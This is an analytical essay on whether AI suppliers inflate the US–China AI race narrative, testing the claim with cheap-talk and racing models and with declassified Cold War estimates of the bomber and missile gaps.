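# How AI suppliers shape the story of a national AI race, tested against Cold War threat inflation

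## Who the suppliers are and what the race claim says

The AI race narrative is the claim that countries are competing for a decisive lead in artificial intelligence and that one's own country must win. In American politics the rival is nearly always China, and companies that sell AI are among the claim's most active promoters. One of them, Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, with a single sentence, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Critics say these firms profit from the claim and exaggerate it, which leads governments and laboratories to give up safety for speed.

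Under the sentence, a QR code led to a letter from Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder and chief executive. Wang wrote of "a new kind of technological arms race". He said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government was outspending Washington about ten to one on putting AI to use. He then made five requests of the US government. It should shift its AI money from research on algorithms towards data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). It should plan for an AI workforce, make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027 and produce more energy. It should also regulate lightly, though with federal standards for testing frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

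Scale supplied data to AI laboratories, multinational companies and governments, according to CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Albergotti's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025) described its network of hundreds of thousands of contractors who label and generate training material. At least two of the letter's five requests, federal money for data and the preparation of agencies' data for AI, would have enlarged Scale's market. That interest does not make the letter wrong, and Albergotti, who had interviewed Wang for Semafor, thought it "a huge mistake" to read such ideas as self-interested hype. Wang had also been warning about China for years. On safety, he told Albergotti that the country needed the right standards, but that "Leadership is the number one goal." In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Contrary Research,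 and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work.

### The suppliers

"Supplier" here means a firm that sells AI chips, cloud computing, AI models or military AI systems. For the Cold War, it means a weapons manufacturer.

Nvidia designs the chips. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres (NVIDIA, 2026). Cloud firms such as Microsoft buy such chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Microsoft's capital spending on AI came to about $80 billion in 2025. Model developers train the systems that people use. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026). Its competitor OpenAI describes a business model that combines advertising, subscriptions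 and usage charges. Palantir supplies language models to armed forces. Scale is also partly a military supplier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that it won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

These firms are one another's customers and rivals. Nolan notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users. The suppliers therefore do not share a single interest. They are also only part of the industry. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes policymakers for fixating on chips, cloud and models and neglecting the energy and industrial inputs these depend on.

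### Three meanings of "race"

Some speakers mean a race to build the most capable model. In the strongest version, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whoever reaches it first keeps the advantage for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Graylin describes and disputes this view of the race in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but grants that the competition and the risks are real. The natural measure of this race is the capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests.

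Others mean a race for worldwide adoption, which Washington calls "diffusion". David Sacks, the Trump administration's first AI czar, took victory to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The stack consists of chips, data storage and models. Phenomenal World (2025) described exporting it as the administration's new priority. A country with the best model could still lose this race if more of the world adopted a cheaper model from another country.

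A third race is for military use. According to Transformer, Wang told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrates new technology into warfare fastest will win. In this race, procurement and training matter as much as the quality of the model.

Evidence about one race is of little use in judging the others. Chan testified that the United States would be clearly ahead if only computing power and the pursuit of AGI mattered, but that doesn't settle who is ahead in factories or in armies. Scale's letter mixes the three races. Its claim about Chinese models is about capability, its ten-to-one figure is about adoption by government, and its slogan is about war.

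Companies also race each other, and this is easy to confuse with a contest between nations. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was talking about commerce when he said that customers "are racing to invest in AI compute" (Fortune, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the only race to AGI that exists in practice is between companies, most of them American.

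### Export controls and preemption

What speakers ask for depends largely on which race they have in mind. The clearest example is export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Denying China chips makes sense if the race is for capability, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls. If the race is for adoption, America should sell as widely as it can, and Nvidia has called the controls "misguided", according to Transformer.

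Each position also suits the firm that holds it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the government required a licence to sell China the H20 chip, which it had designed to comply with earlier rules, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). By August 2026 Nvidia was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese developers whom the controls are meant to hold back. The same race narrative can therefore serve two suppliers that want opposite policies.

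Preemption here means a federal rule that overrides state AI laws. Its supporters argue that a "patchwork" of state rules slows American developers and lets China pull ahead. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made this argument in 2025. Preemption would lower safety only if the federal rule were weaker than the state laws it displaced.

### Threat inflation

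Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence warrants, whether or not the speaker believes it. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, give a similar baseline definition, an attempt to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify", though they concede that many scholars find it imperfect. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and calls a sincere appeal to fear "threat emphasis". The wider definition is more practical for studying suppliers because outsiders can compare a company's statements with the evidence but cannot inspect its beliefs.

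A supplier can give a false impression of the race in several ways. Suppose its own tests put Chinese models nine months behind American ones. If its chief executive tells Congress that the lag is three months, he is lying. If badly designed tests had shown three months and he reported that figure, he would be making an honest mistake. If he mentions only the one test on which a Chinese model came first, he says nothing false but misleads his listeners. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls this last practice spinning. He distinguishes it from lying and from concealment, which means withholding inconvenient facts. He counts all three as deception but excludes honest mistakes.

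Selective emphasis is probably the hardest of these to police. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. Scale's ten-to-one figure, even if accurate, has a similar weakness because it compares only government spending. Private companies do most of the spending in the United States. Chan compared Microsoft's $80 billion in one year with the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms, planned to invest over three years.

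Realists in international relations, who stress that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, object to the idea of threat inflation. As Thrall and Cramer summarise their view, what looks like inflation is usually prudent worst-case planning that looks foolish only in hindsight. The objection has force, and the answer is to judge a claim by the evidence available when the speaker made it. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared a German bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* judges that they were nonetheless right to go ahead, given what they knew. They overestimated their rival without inflating the threat, and they made that mistake without a salesman's influence.

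### Five links

The critics' thesis is a chain of five claims, and each can hold while the next one fails.

1. Suppliers gain from the race narrative, for example through contracts or lighter rules. They could gain without saying a word, if others do the talking. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, find that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the framing.
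2. Suppliers spread it. They do so in advertisements, in testimony and in comments to agencies (OpenAI and Google both used it in theirs on the federal AI Action Plan, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents). Some also fund super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. What they spread may still be true. Firms that sell flood barriers like flood warnings, and some rivers do flood.
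3. The narrative exceeds the evidence. Even then it may have no effect: the Cato Institute chapter, which argues that American leaders exaggerate threats habitually, adds that alarmism "rarely works".
4. The narrative changes decisions. A government that had already made up its mind may only borrow the argument to explain itself. And where the argument does tip the balance, the outcome can be harmless or good. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the Eisenhower administration used the Soviet threat to pass a large education bill, Rosenberg recalls.
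5. The decisions reduce safety. At issue is the safety-speed trade-off, the choice between testing or restricting a system and developing or releasing it sooner. To establish this link, one would have to find a test that a laboratory skipped or a rule that a government dropped because of the foreign rival. Pressure from the company across the street is a different cause.

### Why the Cold War, and where the comparison strains

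In the 1950s American officials twice believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. The bomber gap concerned long-range aircraft. The missile gap was the belief, from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Manufacturers sold the weapons meant to close these gaps, so they had an interest in the claims. The evidence was secret, so the public had to take the danger on trust. Better intelligence later let officials check the estimates against what the Soviet Union had built, a check that has mostly yet to happen for AI.

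The main documents are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US intelligence agencies' agreed written judgments, with dissents in footnotes. They show what the government believed at a given date and who disagreed, both of which a fair test of threat inflation requires. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. Officials had sidelined earlier doubts from the Army and Navy.

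The two gaps are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they cannot show how often such alarms are false. States have also underestimated rivals, including Nazi Germany. The records can still show how an overestimate arises, who uses it, and what happens after the correction.

AI capabilities are generally harder to measure than missile forces. A good photograph can settle whether a missile is at a site, but AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. They judge present measurements of its capabilities imprecise and often off target. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the AI researcher Missy Cummings warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily. Checking is easier in one respect, because anyone can test a Chinese model that its developer has put on the market, whereas Soviet ICBMs were not for sale. The uncertainty is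 worst for military systems and for models that laboratories keep to themselves.

AI also has civilian buyers. A missile manufacturer depended on the government for its sales, whereas Nvidia and Anthropic would have large businesses even if the Pentagon bought nothing. This weakens the simplest version of the charge, that suppliers need a foreign threat to sell their product. Civilian sales give them other reasons to care about policy, since export rules, energy supply and safety law affect nearly everything they sell. AI also carries its own danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humans losing control of AI altogether, whichever country was ahead.

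The last difference is that AI suppliers know more about the technology than the state does, because they build the models and run many of the tests. During the missile gap, the government owned the spy planes and satellites, and few others could afford the means to find foreign missiles, according to the Cato Institute chapter. In its letter to Trump, Scale AI offered the government its "unique insights" into how to adopt AI. Such knowledge is valuable, and officials have few ways to check it. But suppliers who know how AI works may still be guessing, like everyone else, about what China is doing with it.

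## Theory: why a seller might overstate a rival, and what a believed race does to safety

Governments overestimate foreign dangers for many reasons, and sellers are only one possible cause. Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four families: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism, which looks to shared ideas and identities. The claim that AI suppliers inflate the threat from a rival is a domestic politics explanation. It has to be weighed against the others, because a supplier can repeat an exaggeration that it did nothing to cause.

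### Gains for a few, costs for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The Cato Institute chapter *Alarums and Excursions* applies his logic to defence. A weapons programme brings large sums to a few contractors and towns but costs each taxpayer only a little. Contractors therefore have a strong incentive to study and publicise the threat, while checking their claims would take a taxpayer more effort than the potential savings are worth.

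The debate becomes more balanced when the response to a threat also imposes heavy costs on a few, because those few have a reason to inform themselves and fight back. Export industries, for example, may play down a threat if the response would close their markets. Chip export controls fit this case well, since Nvidia loses sales and has the money to argue against them. Preemption of state AI laws is closer to the lopsided case, because developers gain directly while the people those laws protect are numerous and scattered, though state governments may speak for them.

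Contractors are "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras", according to the chapter. They mostly leave detailed talk of danger to officers, politicians and the experts they fund, and they influence Congress through sponsored studies, campaign money and, above all, local jobs. Even local jobs are weak evidence of a contractor's power, because members of Congress press for them unprompted. AI suppliers have been much more willing to talk about the danger themselves, as Scale's full-page ad shows. Perhaps this is because they can pass for experts, which a missile manufacturer could not.

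### Coalitions and their myths

Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* that industrial great powers often expanded to their own ruin because of logrolling, in which groups with narrow interests in colonies, armaments or protected trade backed one another's programmes. They justified the combined programme by claiming that the state could be secure only if it expanded. In Kelly's reading (*China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, 2012), none of the groups really wants a war, but together their demands produce a more belligerent ideology than any of them held alone.

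Snyder also found that the people who promoted these justifications often came to believe them. This is another reason to define threat inflation without considering whether the speaker is sincere.

Snyder calls one recurrent myth the paper tiger. It portrays the rival as implacable and immensely dangerous, yet too weak or irresolute to resist the proposed policy. German naval strategists before the First World War held that Britain would use its fleet to strangle German trade but would not seriously contest Germany's attempt to catch up at sea. An AI version would hold that China is about to overtake the United States and also that one more round of chip controls would end its ability to compete.

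"Win the race" is a good slogan for a coalition because firms that disagree about export controls can all use it, and they can use it to argue for cheaper energy and lighter rules as easily as for federal contracts. But Snyder's worst cases were Germany and Japan. He thought the United States, like most other great powers, learned better from the reactions its aggressive policies provoked, so his theory implies that American myths should be milder and shorter-lived.

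### Control of what others can know

In the case of the Iraq war, the exaggeration came from government. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why open debate failed to correct the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons. Part of his answer is that the administration controlled the intelligence. Before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003, after the invasion.

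Kaufmann also describes a subtler technique, drawn from the theorists Kenneth Arrow and William Riker. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can introduce a second issue that splits the majority against it. In 2001, most American experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq as a regional aggressor. The administration shifted the argument to whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans, rather than dispute that view directly. Few people had settled views on the new question, and few politicians wanted to look soft on it. Similarly, an AI developer who would lose a debate over the need for safety rules could use the race narrative to change the question to whether America should let China get ahead, and might win on that.

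*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes this account of Iraq, arguing that neither the president's powers nor public fear after the September 11 attacks explains why the exaggeration succeeded. The theory also fits AI suppliers imperfectly because, although they control the results of their own tests, others can study China without their permission.

### Explanations that need no seller

Worst-case planning is the simplest alternative. An analyst who cannot see the rival's forces, and who will take the blame for a surprise, leans towards the high end of the range. Kaufmann offers four signs that someone has gone beyond ordinary caution:

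- The claims fall outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible.
- Every doubtful point comes out at its worst, even on questions that have little to do with each other.
- Alarming evidence passes an easier test than reassuring evidence.
- The reasoning is circular. Hostile intentions prove that the weapons exist, for instance, and the weapons prove the intentions.

The second sign is weaker than it looks, because a planner whose job is to assume the worst will do so on every question in good faith. Circular reasoning and double standards are harder to excuse. The Cato Institute chapter suggests that scholars diagnose honest error too readily, partly because it flatters them by implying that leaders who misperceive threats just need better analysts. That warning is fair, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty in any particular case.

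A second alternative is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond, and their response looks like proof that the first state was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst where attack is easier than defence and where the two require similar weapons, so that neither side can show it is only protecting itself. The second condition probably holds for AI, since the same model can find a software flaw for a defender or an attacker. In a security dilemma, the threat a state fears is real, but it is partly a result of the state's own policy.

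Politicians and armed services can also exaggerate threats for their own ends, with firms following them. The Cato Institute chapter argues that a service comes to exist for a particular way of fighting, and that it promotes the threats that suit it while neglecting those that would force it to reorganise. Presidents have limited time and political capital, so they compromise with the services on the budget and then defend the result with the services' own arguments. A president who wants to cut military spending has an incentive to play threats down. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (2004) describes a long tradition of leaders overstating threats when preparing the public for exertion and sacrifice.

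These explanations overlap, and several can be true at once. Each does, however, imply something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Concentrated gains | Firms that profit from the response raise the alarm, while equally well-informed firms that would pay for it play the danger down. |
| Coalitions | The shared slogan is more extreme than what the members say separately, and it supports demands that conflict. |
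| Control of information | Exaggeration is worst where outsiders cannot see the evidence, and later disclosures contradict the official selection. |
| Worst-case planning | People with nothing to gain make the same error and drop it when better evidence arrives. |
| Security dilemma | The rival does build up, but in response to one's own build-up. |
| Politicians and services | Each service fears the weapons that its own would counter, and politicians' warnings follow elections and budgets. |

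### Advice from a biased expert

A government that knows a supplier has a motive to exaggerate can allow for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much useful advice can still get through. A well-informed sender (here, the seller) sends a message to a receiver (the buyer), who then acts. The buyer cannot verify the message, and sending it does not directly affect either side's payoff.

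Let the rival's strength be a number *x*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows *x*. The buyer chooses how much to spend and wants to spend *x*. The seller wants the buyer to spend *x* + *b*, where *b* is the seller's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the level it wants. With a bias of 0.1, a seller who sees a strength of 0.3 wants the buyer to spend 0.4.

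Exact reports cannot last. If the buyer believed them, the seller would add 0.1 to each one. The buyer would learn to subtract 0.1, the seller would then add 0.2, and so on. Only a coarse message survives, such as "weak" or "strong", with a cut *c* between them. A buyer who hears "weak" knows only that the strength lies between 0 and *c*, and so spends *c*/2. A buyer who hears "strong" spends (1 + *c*)/2. The cut has to sit where the seller is indifferent between the two messages, which means that the seller's preferred level lies halfway between the two responses:

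*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, and the buyer spends either 0.15 or 0.65. A seller who sees exactly 0.3 wants the buyer to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. A third credible message would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. The cut reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or higher the buyer should ignore the seller. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that communication takes this form but showed that the theorem is correct.

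In this example the seller calls the rival strong 70% of the time, yet the buyer does not overspend on average, because it takes "strong" to mean 0.65, the true average strength of the rivals described that way. But the buyer responds the same way to a rival of strength 0.35 as to one of strength 0.95, so it overreacts to the first and underreacts to the second. The advice still helps, cutting the buyer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The seller would also do better if it could commit to telling the truth, since its average loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.010.

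So a seller's motive to exaggerate produces an exaggerated belief only if the buyer also has some failing. The obvious one is credulity, since a buyer who takes the seller's figure at face value spends 0.1 too much almost every time.

In the model, the buyer cannot check the seller's claim but is still right on average, because it knows the size of the seller's bias and discounts the claim accordingly. The buyer is misled when it cannot check the bias either, for instance because a supplier has paid for a study by an apparently independent expert. The contractors who let others speak for them avoid the discount that buyers would apply to their own claims.

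The buyer may also share the seller's interest. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, the model's main idea is that two sides can tell each other more when their preferences are closer. But an official who wants a bigger programme has little reason to discount an alarm that helps to get it, and the cost falls on taxpayers, who have no part in the exchange. In Kaufmann's account of Iraq, for example, the US government paid for intelligence from defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Hussein's overthrow. Analysts at two intelligence agencies warned repeatedly that such sources were unreliable. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld responded by setting up an office that was willing to validate the defectors' claims.

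Much evidence about AI is more reliable than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with one in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the second approach, a sceptical buyer treats silence as a clue. If the government knows that a supplier has compared Chinese and American models but won't release the result, the comparison probably showed a comfortable American lead. Test scores for Chinese models on public sale are close to this second approach, while claims about secret Chinese military systems are closer to cheap talk.

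### The leader's choice in a race

The last step in the critics' argument, from believing in a race to cutting safety, also has a standard model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

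A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stays behind, so overtaking is worthwhile only when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* exceeds 1.

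With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a misinformed leader, but their formula shows what one would do. A leader wrongly told that its lead is only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which raises the risk to 75% and gains it nothing, since it would have won anyway.

Underestimating a rival is also dangerous in the model. A leader who believes its lead is 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75. If the rival knows the true gap is 0.4, it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35. It will do so because overtaking gives it a payoff of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 for staying behind. The leader then loses the race, and the risk of disaster is about 65%. Critics of the race narrative rarely mention this case.

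Two features of the formula limit how much a story about China can affect safety. First, the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival. If an American laboratory is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor with the same enmity, it will choose a safety of 0.125 whether Chinese developers are 0.2 or 0.4 behind. Second, the enmity in the derivation is the follower's. American talk of victory lowers safety if it makes Chinese developers dread an American win more, or if American developers come to believe that it has done so. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity to 1 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4. This is another case of Jervis's dilemma, in which both sides give up safety.

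More information can raise the risk even when it is accurate. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 37.5% risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 63% if each knows only its own, and 59% if everything is public. A team that knows the race is close cuts safety sharply, while a team that cannot tell keeps a moderate level of it. Correcting an exaggerated claim about a rival therefore makes the leader safer, but revealing that a race really is close does not.

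The results assume a harsh form of competition in which safety reduces speed one for one, the first AI decides everything, each team chooses only once, and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. They depend heavily on the winner-take-all assumption. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and even a small lead allows full safety. A race for adoption is closer to this case, because the runner-up still has customers.

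Bova and colleagues use the same property to analyse the Windfall Clause, a remedy that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers who adopt it promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If all of them pledged half to causes they value as highly as their own profit, an enmity of 0.8 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.4. A developer leading by 0.4 would then choose full safety.

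### When a warning speeds up a rival

Suppliers also issue warnings about their own products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers the related possibility that a warning is true and a competitor reads it as news of progress.

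In Ding's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. But advanced laboratories find dangerous capabilities more often, so a rival that sees the warning infers that the other laboratory may be ahead, and may start its own next project sooner. Laboratories with valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and therefore infers less progress from a warning than it otherwise would, even though it accepts the danger as real.

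Ding works through an example with invented numbers. The rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the sender is advanced. Each row of the table has a different outside reward for publishing a warning, such as a subsidy.

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
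| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model. Publishing and being chased both burden the laboratory, so it warns only if the benefit to defenders outweighs the extra danger from the chase. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity, remove that guarantee. A firm that gains customers or influence from its warnings may publish ones that leave everyone less safe, even if they are true. The confidential channel does so well because it lets advanced laboratories alert defenders without alerting the competitor, although it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning.

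The acceleration occurs only if the rival can still contest the lead. If the sender were uncatchable, news of its progress would discourage the rival. The guarantee holds only if the sender fears the same accident as everyone else, and it fails if a warning protects the sender's own users while the chase endangers outsiders. Because the evidence in the model is always verified, Ding's result applies to honest warnings about a laboratory's own systems. The work of Sobel and Crawford covers unverifiable claims about China.

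### When competitors can hold back

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms could do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more capable of the two firms' AI systems is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

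Whether the firms race depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm would want to abandon on its own. In between, both patterns are equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example. When the firms are tied, keeping pace with safety research is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit, and racing is worth about 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it would rather race, although both firms would be better off if neither did.

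In the middle range, then, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A claim that the rival will never slow down can become true there because firms believe it. Since the claim exaggerates the rival's intentions, an accurate measurement of the rival's models would not correct it. Where the danger is low, such a claim changes nothing, because the firms would race regardless. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier.

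Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. A firm that can develop models in secret can break an understanding and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint can survive a short delay in detection, but if the danger never rises above that range, restraint collapses once the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track models before release.

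The model assumes that a disaster ruins both firms equally, that both know how dangerous racing is, and that neither can speed up safety research. A firm that thinks the danger is small, or expects to survive a disaster that ruins its rival, has much less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but both governments would have to be willing to let the evaluators into their laboratories.

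## What the declassified estimates show about the bomber and missile gaps

### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day counted 28 Bisons, new long-range jet bombers, flying overhead in three formations. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that many. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history printed with the original estimates, the attachés had apparently seen the same ten aircraft more than once. Nobody has confirmed this, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

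In March 1956 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison bombers and 35 Bear turboprop bombers, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". In early 1957 they forecast 800 bombers for mid-1960, although their count of bombers in service had not changed between January and October 1956. Army intelligence dissented, pointing out that Soviet factories were building two or three Bisons a month and would have to average more than ten to reach the forecast.

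The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, according to the CIA history. By August 1960 the agencies estimated the heavy bomber force at 135 aircraft, including tankers, about a sixth of the number they had forecast for that summer.

CIA economists found part of the error by reading the numbers on aircraft tails. The rules of the time left military analysis to the armed services, but the economists had access to the bomber data because they estimated what Soviet forces cost. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had calculated output from the floor space of the Bison plant in Moscow, two shifts of workers and a "learning curve" borrowed from American aircraft companies, which implied that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. But the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29.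 The economists concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, so output was about half what the Air Force supposed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that its figure fitted what everyone knew of Soviet intentions.

In 1958 the intelligence agencies cut their forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 from 400–600 to 100–200. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a White House aide, compares that year's main estimate with its predecessor. In August 1958 the president told Senator Stuart Symington, who was pressing him about Soviet missiles, that the Soviets had carried out "only a small fraction of what certain people estimated". He added that the error had led to mistakes in American programmes, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. The department's *Editorial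 Note* on a briefing early the next year records that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reported very little Soviet production of heavy bombers.

### From 500 missiles to a few launchers

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In December the American agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. In 1958 they wrote that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten ICBMs in 1959, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

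A footnote explained that the figures of 100 and 500 had been "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce. They were not an estimate of what the Soviet Union would want or own. John Eisenhower's summary for the White House that year gives the figure of 500 without this caution. Kaplan believes that Air Force analysts had carried the number over from their discredited bomber forecast. The footnote is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it.

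A missile is useless without a launcher and its fuelling, guidance and test equipment, so from 1960 the agencies treated launchers as the main measure. The table gives the number of launchers in every row except the first. In the two estimates from 1961, the mid-1961 column shows current strength. The other figures dated 1960 and 1961 are forecasts.

| Estimate | Whose figure | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
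|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Agreed | 500 missiles possible in 1961 or 1962 | None |
| February 1960 | Agreed | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Agreed | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
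| September 1961 | Agreed | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| October 1963 | Agreed | None | 105–120 (on 1 October) |
| Later CIA analysis | | 4 | 91 |

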